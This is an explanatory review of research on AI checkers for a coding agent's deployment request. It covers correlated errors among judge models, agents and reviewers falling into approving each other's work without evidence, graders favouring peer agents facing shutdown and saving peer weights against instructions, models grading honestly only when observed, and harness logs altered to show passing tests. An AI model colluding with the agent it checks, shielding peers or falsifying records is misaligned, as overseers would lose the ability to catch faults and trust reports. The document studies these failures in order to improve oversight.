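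*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking a coding agent's next action doesn't help at some steps and leads to worse choices at others. When the checker looked only at the final steps, about 4% of the total, the agent solved 76.6% of its tasks at 1.29 times the cost. A deployment request also comes near the end, when the agent treats its work as finished.

### Four ways to be independent

A company that says an "independent" model reviewed the patch could mean several things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates a reviewer's context, timing, role and model, and treats the information it receives as a further setting. For the coding agent's request, the useful distinctions are these:

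| Independence | What it requires | What the agent and checker may still share |
|---|---|---|
| New context | The checker starts without the conversation that produced the patch | The same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge |
| Different model | Another model, usually from another developer, does the check | Similar training, and the same misleading log |
| Different information | The checker runs the tests or queries the authorisation server itself | The same misreading of what the results mean |
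| No subordination | The agent cannot instruct or overrule the checker | The same model and the same record |

An arrangement can have one of these properties and lack the others. A fresh copy of the coding agent's model has a new context, but it may repeat the original mistake. Another company's model may avoid that mistake and still accept a false test report. Subordination can cancel the benefit of the other properties. In an earlier pilot by Song, a worker, a verifier and a director worked in sequence, and the later models, which could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them.

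### What a second approval is worth

Suppose two checkers judge each justification, and the action goes ahead only if both approve. Let m1 and m2 be the probabilities that each checker misses a false justification, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they always miss the same cases. The probability that both miss is:

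P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The product m1·m2 is the answer for independent misses, and the rest of the formula adds the effect of shared blind spots.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 justifications, 100 are false. Each checker misses 20% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. For simplicity, we assume throughout that the wrong rejections are independent.

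| Arrangement | False ones approved | Sound ones approved | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One checker | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two checkers, r = 0 | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two checkers, r = 0.5 | 12 | 812 | 1.5% |

If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 false justifications that got past the first. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, it catches only 8, because a justification that fooled the first checker now has a 60% chance of fooling the second. In either case, the second checker rejects another 43 sound requests. At r = 0.5, the company loses about five sound requests for each extra false one it stops, compared with fewer than three if the misses were independent.

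Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. The effective number measures how much averaging the judges' verdicts reduces random error, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a vote.

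### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, HELM, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture.

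The 60% measures how often two models' wrong answers match when both are wrong, so it is not a value for r. It matters most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares, because such a checker approves an error whenever it has made the same one. As expected, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

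Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation the formula needs, or something close to it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, had the most correlated errors, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

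Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This makes r = 0.5 a reasonable guess for two frontier checkers, but only a guess, because Hossain and colleagues counted every wrong choice, while r in the calculation covers only false justifications that the checkers miss.

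Much weaker models made quite different mistakes. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok voting alone.

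Some of the measured overlap may come from bad answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random and the correlation barely changed, but they tested only small models. Frontier judges make so few errors that a few bad labels could account for a larger share of them, so the true correlation may be somewhat below 0.56. Ambiguous questions do not explain all of the overlap, however, because Kohli's nine judges still provided only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer.

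An operator can't trust a panel just because the average correlation between its judges' votes is low. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which judges that favoured a response for its position on the page chose the wrong one. As these cases rose to 20% of the total, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts got worse. To detect this, the operator needs some cases with trustworthy answers, such as old deployment requests whose outcomes it has since established.

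### Does the checker's model family matter?

The studies of correlated errors mostly compare judges with one another. A different comparison, between the checker and the author of the work, gives better news about using another company's model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine kinds of task. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as:

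Gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

In the earlier calculation, 90% of the justifications were sound before any check, and 97.7% of those that one checker approved were sound, a gain of 7.7 percentage points. This gain is a more useful measure than the checker's overall accuracy, because a checker that approved everything would be 90% accurate but have a gain of zero.

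Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. A checker accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at checking other families' work but more likely to approve their own mistakes. Self-checks may add so little partly because strong models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

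The benefit of checking also depended on the task. It was largest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can test an answer without finding it from scratch, and smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A deployment request contains both kinds of claim. A checker can work through the logic of a patch, but it can't establish by reasoning alone whether two people approved the patch.

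These results are compatible with Hossain and colleagues' finding that frontier judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. A checker from another family can be better at catching the mistakes of the model it checks and still share many of its own mistakes with a second checker. But Lu and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters. If frontier models are converging on the same errors, switching families may now help less.

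### An experiment on cross-model review

Song tested a checker from another company on work closer to the coding agent's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the artifacts in ten arrangements and 900 sessions.

One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer of this material, since its review alone also found 64 errors. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

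The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. Separating them would require each model to write some of the artifacts and review all of them. Using a different model is not enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The results also varied by type of artifact. Fresh reviews by Claude had the highest score of any arrangement on code, but every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

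The counts also give a rough estimate of r. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which by the formula gives an r of about 0.31. That is lower than for the frontier judges, but still far from independence. The estimate depends on an automatic matcher, which could credit a reviewer that flagged the right line for the wrong reason. The matcher may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because the artifacts were in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

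Song found a more serious problem when auditing the records. The same-model reviews had run inside Claude Code, and the session that managed them also wrote up the results and kept no raw output. In one run of self-reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The script may have copied real reviews or supplied findings that no review had produced. Song could not determine which from the files and excluded the run.

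Excluding the run reduced a fresh session's scoring advantage over self-review from 4.1 points to 1.5, a difference that could easily have been chance. The comparison of 56.7% with 42.7% did not include that run, but its Claude reviews came through the same process. The experiment relied on an agent's own record of what the reviewers found, and Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

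### What the checker gets to see

Running a program can tell a checker more than another reading of its code. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models read 3,241 programs and vote on whether each was correct. The majority was right 82.4% of the time. Running about a fifth of each problem's tests, with no model involved in the verdict, gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time. The models voted four to three to reject one program that used an unusual but correct formula, and one of them gave a mistaken derivation of its own. When the tests ran the formula, it produced the right results.

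The comparison favours the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full test set, which included the sampled tests. The judges also included small models such as GPT-4o mini. The tests' errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with one another (0.28). The benefit came from greater accuracy, especially on close votes, and there is no sign that it came from statistical independence. In the two-checker formula, better information can help by lowering m even when r stays the same.

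How the company uses the result also matters. When Shu gave the tests one of the seven votes, they could change the outcome only where the panel had split four to three, which was about 16% of cases. Even with the best replacement rule, the panel reached only 85.6%, less than the tests achieved alone. If an independent server reports that the coding agent's tests failed, the release gate should stop the deployment, however many models approved the patch.

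Leaving out the agent's own explanation can improve a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or its tools' results. The agent therefore can't use its comments to talk the checker into approval, and malicious instructions in files or web pages that the tools read don't reach the checker. When Anthropic included the comments and results, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

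Even so, the full system missed 17% of those 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but accepted a permission that did not cover the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the checker accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The coding agent's claim that "two people approved it" could lead a checker to make the same mistake if the approvals were for an earlier build.

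Withholding the tool results also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, this checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Including the results from the agent's log would help only if the log were accurate. A checker that sees only the agent's account can judge whether the account is consistent and would justify the action if true, but it cannot judge whether the account is true.

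Adding more checkers that read only the logs does not help when the logs are false but entirely consistent. Suppose ten of the 100 false justifications in the calculation rest on such logs. The checkers cannot tell these ten from sound requests, so they will approve them just as readily, whichever companies made the models. To catch them, at least one checker has to get the test results from the server that ran the tests and the approvals from the system where the two people gave them.

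## Could the agent and its checker collude?

Suppose the checker queries the test server, sees that two tests failed, and approves the coding agent's patch anyway. It may share the agent's gap in knowledge and not understand why the failures matter. Its training may have rewarded approval so often that it approves almost anything. Or it may recognise that the patch is bad and approve it because it is, in some sense, on the agent's side. Only the last case is collusion, in which an interest or understanding shared with the author leads the checker to approve work it could tell is bad.

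The release manager sees the same approval in every case, but the remedies differ. If the checker shares the agent's blind spot, a checker from another developer may not. If the checker habitually approves patches, better training may correct that. Neither remedy is sure to help if the checker detects that the patch is bad and approves it anyway.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two observations would separate them, at least in principle:

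| Why the checker approved | Does it find the fault when no approval is at stake? | Does it reject the same fault from an unrelated author? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No | No |
| Approval pays | Yes | No |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes |

The company can test whether the checker is able to find the fault by showing it the patch in a new conversation and asking only for a list of faults. It can also test whether the author matters by submitting the same patch under the name of an author with no connection to the agent's operator. If both names belonged to that operator's agents, a checker that protected everything the operator ships would treat them alike and appear to approve everyone's work.

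A test for favouritism has to use the same patch throughout. The models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than comparable ones from other models, even though the answers weren't labelled by author. If the test used different patches with comparable faults, a blind spot would look like favouritism.

When several judges score many authors, statistics can do some of this work. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, uses an additive model, which in its general form is:

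s_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here s_ij is the score that judge i gives author j, μ is the overall average, a_i is the judge's general leniency and b_j is the author's quality. Favouritism would appear in e_ij, the part left over, when judge and author come from the same family. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.075 above the average as a judge, which would have looked like favouritism without the correction for leniency. But it scored its own family 0.009 lower than expected from its leniency and that family's quality. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured its own family by only 0.012, while the largest e_ij between models from different families was 0.058.

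### What silence is worth

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent, and can hide it but not forge it. The agent may therefore pay the supervisor to keep quiet, and the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much as silence. In a simplified version, with a penalty added for supervisors who get caught, a supervisor who finds a fault reports it only if:

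r + qF ≥ S

S is the supervisor's gain from staying silent, r is the reward for reporting a fault, q is the chance that a hidden fault comes to light, and F is the penalty if it does. If S = 100, q = 5% and F = 1,000, the expected penalty is 50, so r must be at least 50 to make reporting worth as much as silence. Doubling q to 10% would make the reward unnecessary. If q stays at 5% but the supervisor can't pay a penalty above 200, the expected penalty falls to 10 and r must be at least 90.

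Rewarding a supervisor for reporting faults gives it a reason to invent them if it can. Tirole's supervisor cannot do this, but a language model can write a plausible objection to almost any patch. The company would have to reward only objections it can confirm, for example by reproducing the failure.

Bribes don't work on a model, so something else has to serve as S. The obvious candidate is training reward, if the checker gets more of it when the agent's work passes. A goal that both models have acquired would also serve. So would a shared operator that wants the release, much as an auditor may want to please the firm that pays for the audit. Even without asking for leniency, an operator that keeps replacing checkers that block too many releases will end up with a lenient one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends overseers with no stake in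 the main reward, which in Tirole's terms means making S as small as possible.

The other terms are harder to translate. In training, a developer can supply r by rewarding the checker for finding confirmed faults, and F by deducting reward for approvals that turn out badly. It is less clear that a deployed model responds to the prospect of a penalty. In the simulated markets of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that somebody would monitor them reduced collusion only slightly. In one arrangement, telling an agent that its thoughts would be monitored increased collusion.

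### When approval pays

A shared training reward can ruin a checker without any agreement between it and the agent it checks. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers and judge them against a checklist, then trained it on its own verdicts. The reward it gave itself rose, while its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more generously, and it learned to judge more generously. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and counter it by training the verdicts on labelled examples and penalising blanket approval.

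Rewarding the checker for accuracy does not remove every shortcut. *V1* (2026) describes a joint training scheme in which the agent can drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong solutions. These are easy to mark as wrong, so the checker earns a high reward for accurate verdicts on useless work.

The feedback that a checker receives after training can have a similar effect. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game devised by Shi and colleagues. Two agents each complete a task and then review the other's work, and they repeat this ten times. A reviewer may approve only after reading the complete log. But logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so a reviewer that follows the rule must always reject. Each agent then learns whether its verdict was correct. Because the work is usually right, reviewers that follow the rule are repeatedly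 told they were wrong. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with ten models, both agents came to approve without the complete log in 93.6% of runs.

Luo and colleagues worked out how large a penalty would stop this. Let approval earn 1 point if the work is right and lose 1 + λ if it is wrong, while rejection loses 1 if the work is right and earns 1 if it is wrong. If the work is right with probability p, unsupported approval stops paying only when:

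λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty λ must be at least 11.4 when p is 87%, as in the game, and at least 196 when p is 99%. These minimums follow from Tirole's inequality with no reward for reporting. At 87%, S is 2 × 0.87 = 1.74, because rejecting right work scores 2 points less than approving it. The chance q that the work is wrong is 0.13, and F is 2 + λ. A more reliable author makes a larger penalty necessary to deter a careless checker, because the careless checker is then wrong less often.

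Luo and colleagues stopped rewarding lucky guesses. During training, a reviewer without the log got 0 for rejecting and −1 for approving, whether or not the work was right. On new sequences of tasks, the share of rounds in which both agents approved without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss of ability at the tasks. The trained reviewer also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained agent. However, the method needs something outside the agents' control to confirm that the log arrived, and they tested it in only one environment.

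The original behaviour, described as collusion, is better evidence that approval is rewarded than that models shield bad work, because most of the work was right and the reviewers could not read the logs. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether three models would shield bad work. After pairs had fallen into the habit of approving each other, Cahyono lifted the message limit, so that reviewers could see the evidence, and planted faults in one agent's work. The reviewers used the evidence, and accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases.

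The habit was hard to break. When Cahyono left the limit in place but told the pairs that rewards had stopped, both agents still approved in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds in the three models. Deducting 10 points for every approval without the log had no significant effect, even though this cancelled out the most an agent could earn by giving one. An agent also gained when its partner judged it correctly, so continuing the arrangement may still have seemed worthwhile. An audit message naming the violation cut the rate to 19% in GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% in the other two models.

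Replacing the checker helped only briefly while the rewards continued. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh agent from another developer. The new agent rejected at first, but in 69 of 90 runs the pair was approving without logs again within five rounds. If the company tells its checker after each release whether the patch worked, that feedback could lead any model it buys to approve without logs too.

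### Setting the author against the checker

Some training schemes pit the agent against its checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a helpful prover learns to write correct and convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" one learns to write convincing solutions with subtle errors. The verifier learns to tell the correct solutions from the flawed ones and is rewarded for judging them accurately, so it gains nothing by letting the sneaky prover succeed.

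A verifier could still learn only the habits of one opponent, so the researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifier. They counted an attack as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. This is a demanding test for blind spots, and it also removes one source of S from training. It does not cover the case where a verifier can spot the error but ignores it for some other reason.

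### Two provers in separate rooms

Cryptographers have worked out what a questioner can learn from witnesses who may be colluding. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, which tries to convince the verifier of a claim whether or not it is true. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) added a second prover. The two provers may agree on any strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin, like suspects who rehearse an alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms.

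For example, two provers might claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. The verifier asks one prover for the colour of a region, and asks the other about either the same region or a neighbour. The answers must agree if the region is the same and differ if the regions are neighbours. If the claim is false, any colouring the provers agreed on has at least one border with the same colour on both sides, and with enough random questions the verifier will probably find such a border. But if the second prover could hear the first question and answer, it could choose a colour that fits.

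Provers who can talk freely are in effect one prover. A verifier with one prover can check exactly the claims that a computer could settle using a moderate amount of memory, a class called PSPACE. If the verifier has two provers who can't communicate, it can check a class called NEXP, which includes claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. Computer scientists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE. The extra power comes entirely from checking one prover's answers against the other's.

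Two copies of one model may coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict the other from what it would do itself. Cahyono cites earlier work in which models that could not communicate converged on the same choice more often if they came from the same family. This alone does not break the 1988 condition, because the theory already allows a joint plan, and identical weights amount to a very thorough one. The verifier is protected because neither prover knows what the other has been asked. If the release manager asks both copies whether the patch is safe, that protection is lost, because both can follow a plan of always saying yes.

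An ordinary review breaks the condition that the agent and checker can't communicate, since the checker reads what the agent wrote. Hiding the agent's comments narrows this channel, but the checker still has to see the patch. A memory that both models can use is another channel, and in 2026 supposedly isolated agents found a channel themselves. Most of a deployment request also lacks the structure of a map. Two models that have read the same false log will give matching answers even if they can't communicate.

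### Do models shield other models?

The closest evidence that a checker will knowingly grade too leniently comes from experiments in which a bad grade has consequences for the agent being graded. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of work by Potter and colleagues, asked models to grade another agent that the operator would shut down if it failed. In one scenario, the figures showed steady losses and the company's rules required the lowest grade. The grader also had a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

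Across five models, graders tilted their evaluations in the other agent's favour, and did so more when the two had worked well together. This resembles collusion, though nobody had offered the graders anything. The graders do not seem to have been loyal to AI systems in particular, because four of the models showed no significant difference when the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job. They may have been reluctant to harm a colleague, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

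The same study contains better evidence that models can act knowingly. In other scenarios, models disobeyed instructions by saving a peer model's weights, the files that make up the model. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 did this, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and justified going ahead, though the exact share may be off because another model classified the reasoning. Other models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task. A refusal may be inconvenient, but unlike a false pass, it is visible to the operator.

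It is unclear how far this applies to code review, because the graders knew that a low mark would end somebody's existence or employment, while a rejected patch usually goes back for another attempt. An operator can at least avoid giving the checker this motive by not telling it what will happen to an agent that fails.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can explain most bad approvals without assuming that the checker is trying to help the agent. Models make many of the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overestimates another model's accuracy when both give the same wrong answer.

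Some of the evidence on self-preference also fits this explanation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did, but revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias. If the judges had been deliberately favouring themselves, the bias should have grown once they could see the names. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is less reassuring, since it found that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them. But familiarity could explain this too, because a model may find text close to its own habits easier both to recognise and to approve.

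The sceptic is probably right about most failures seen so far. The company should still measure its checker's error rate on this particular agent's work, as Kim and colleagues recommend for any pair of model and judge, because that measurement is useful whatever causes the errors.

But the evidence cannot rule out rare collusion. If a reviewer accepts none of 45 planted faults, its true acceptance rate could still be about 6%, even if the cases are independent. Cahyono's 45 cases for each model came from only 15 histories, so the real uncertainty is larger. A checker might also be lenient only in cases that matter to it, which would barely change its average over routine patches. Automated monitors can also mistake honest coordination among groups of agents for collusion, as *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out.

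There is also some evidence that certain models grade honestly only when observed. The peer-preservation study tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, and found that the rate of this behavior rose from 0.7% to 5.0% over the later stages of training. A checker like that could pass both tests in the table above, because the tests work only if the checker cannot tell a planted case from a real request.

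## What can be proved from a log that the agent's own side writes?

Even a checker with no reason to favour the agent usually has to rely on the log of the run. For the coding agent's request, the release manager would look there for the test results, the approvals and the scan. How much these records can prove depends on who wrote them.

### How a run gets into the log

As the harness carries out the model's requests, it saves a log of the exchange as a chat transcript, a structured file or a database. The harness is the convenient place to keep a log because every request and result passes through it. The company that hosts the model may keep a copy of the messages, and the operating system could report which programs ran, but normally nobody compares either with the harness's log.

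*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an audit log to which the software only adds entries. One of these logs had a checksum, but the same software computed it. The other thirteen frameworks had nothing comparable. On a finer scale, fourteen of the sixteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal use.

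A language model audited each framework by reading its source code, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another developer repeated the audit and also found no such record. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit also left out closed-source products such as Claude Code.

### A valid seal on a false record

A framework could easily add a hash chain, which exposes later changes to a log. Dai and colleagues tested whether this helps when the harness writes something false in the first place. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then tampered with the harness. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that the whole test suite had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, because it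 covered whatever the harness wrote and nobody changed the files afterwards.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them and returned a message requesting a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It handled calls with an unsupported argument the same way. As a result, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had tool calls missing from the record (37 of 412 calls). The model received the rejection messages, but someone reading the file later could not tell that the rejections had happened.

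The refused calls never ran, so these files could still be right about what the agent did, but they left out some of what it tried to do. That matters to an auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried to skip a scan. The problem also varied with the model. By a slightly stricter count, SWE-agent produced misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator who changes the model may therefore need to check the logs again.

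Of the 365 untouched records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from one harness, SWE-agent. But nothing in the misleading records distinguished them from the others.

### What a careful reader can see

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could tell a good record from a bad one. They ran five harnesses on fourteen short coding tasks and gave the records to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final change to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

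In 91% of runs, Claude correctly named the fault the agent had worked on when it had the records. DeepSeek did so in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them did so in more than 17% of runs. The two outside items explain part of this success, since Claude named the fault in 64% of runs when it had those items but no log.

The models were much worse at judging what their answers rested on. They had to quote their evidence and label whether each quotation was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. The researchers then checked these labels with a fixed rule that identified who had written each passage. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were corroborated under the rule. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

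The rule was lenient because it counted tool output as corroboration, even though the harness had filed that output. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from the two outside items, though the study's design kept that share low. Some quotations, including 15% of DeepSeek's, did not appear in the material. When people judged the authorship of 100 quotations, they agreed with the rule on 82, and for most of the other 18 they couldn't find the passage.

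The readers also had to spot altered records. In each of 115 copies, the researchers removed one entry, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a pass, for example) or added one for something that never happened. They refined the method until Claude, shown the original and altered copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The results therefore apply to fairly careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to catch.

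Claude flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. DeepSeek also flagged 49% of the altered records, but 20% of the untouched ones. Gemini flagged 85% and 42%. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, of which 100 are altered. At these rates, Claude would flag about 49 altered records and 47 untouched ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. Gemini would flag about 85 altered records and 375 untouched ones. Human readers did worse than Claude. Three people judged each record, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. These readers were volunteers from the researchers' own institution, and professional auditors might do better.

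Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither could tell the two kinds apart. The invented paragraph was easier to catch because the record contained no matching test output. Claude rejected all 14 records with that paragraph, and DeepSeek rejected 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A release manager would therefore do better to ask a checker for the output behind each claimed test than for a summary of the run.

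### Adding a second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of what happened. A harness can put anything in its log, but to get work done it has to send messages to the model and run programs on a machine. The researchers recorded the run at both points. A proxy, which relays messages between the harness and the model, copied every request and reply. A separate monitor listed the programs started and the files changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness.

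Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It splits the record into units, each a model message, a tool request or a tool output. A unit that appears in the ledger but not in the record is an omission, and a unit in the record with no match in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. In the aider test, these comparisons found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs. Harnesses also write some text that never goes to the model, so the software needs a short list of exemptions for each record format.

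Those exemptions are the weak point of such a test, because researchers who write them after seeing the records can remove false alarms one by one. The results below differ mainly in how much of the test the researchers settled before they saw the records.

| Records tested | Alterations found | Untouched records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
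| Runs with DeepSeek V4, some exemptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 with the full list |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The best evidence is the first GPT-5.5 test, where the researchers committed to every rule before the runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 untouched records. It did report SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of the 84, but those calls really were missing. The software also flagged all 199 untouched records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of the wrong runs, so it was not simply too lenient to raise an alarm. Still, no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, and the records covered only fourteen tasks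 of at most seven minutes each.

In a harder test, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an invention that the software would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 attempts repeated a sentence that appeared in the run, and all of them succeeded, because the software checked only that the ledger contained the sentence somewhere. A one-line repair then let each ledger entry account for only one unit, and the model failed in all 50 attempts of the second round. But the stricter check also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 untouched records from one harness.

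A second writer adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much.

The good detection results come from the mechanical comparison. Giving the ledger to model readers achieved much less. They named the fault about as often as they had without it, and much of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it is unclear whether they could have found any.

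### What the ledger misses

The comparison shows whether the harness's record matches what passed between the harness, the model and the machine. If the coding agent falsely reports that the scan was clean, as agents often do about their own work, a harness that records accurately will log the false report and so will the ledger, so the comparison will find no mismatch.

A dishonest harness can exploit this by giving the model the same false result that it puts in the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that turned a failed test into a pass before the model saw it, so the proxy copied the false result. In the two runs where the fault remained at the end, Claude correctly said so when it had only the harness's record, but when it also had the ledger, it said that the agent had fixed the fault. The monitor on the machine recorded each test program's exit code, a number that indicates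 success or failure. These codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and the monitor raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

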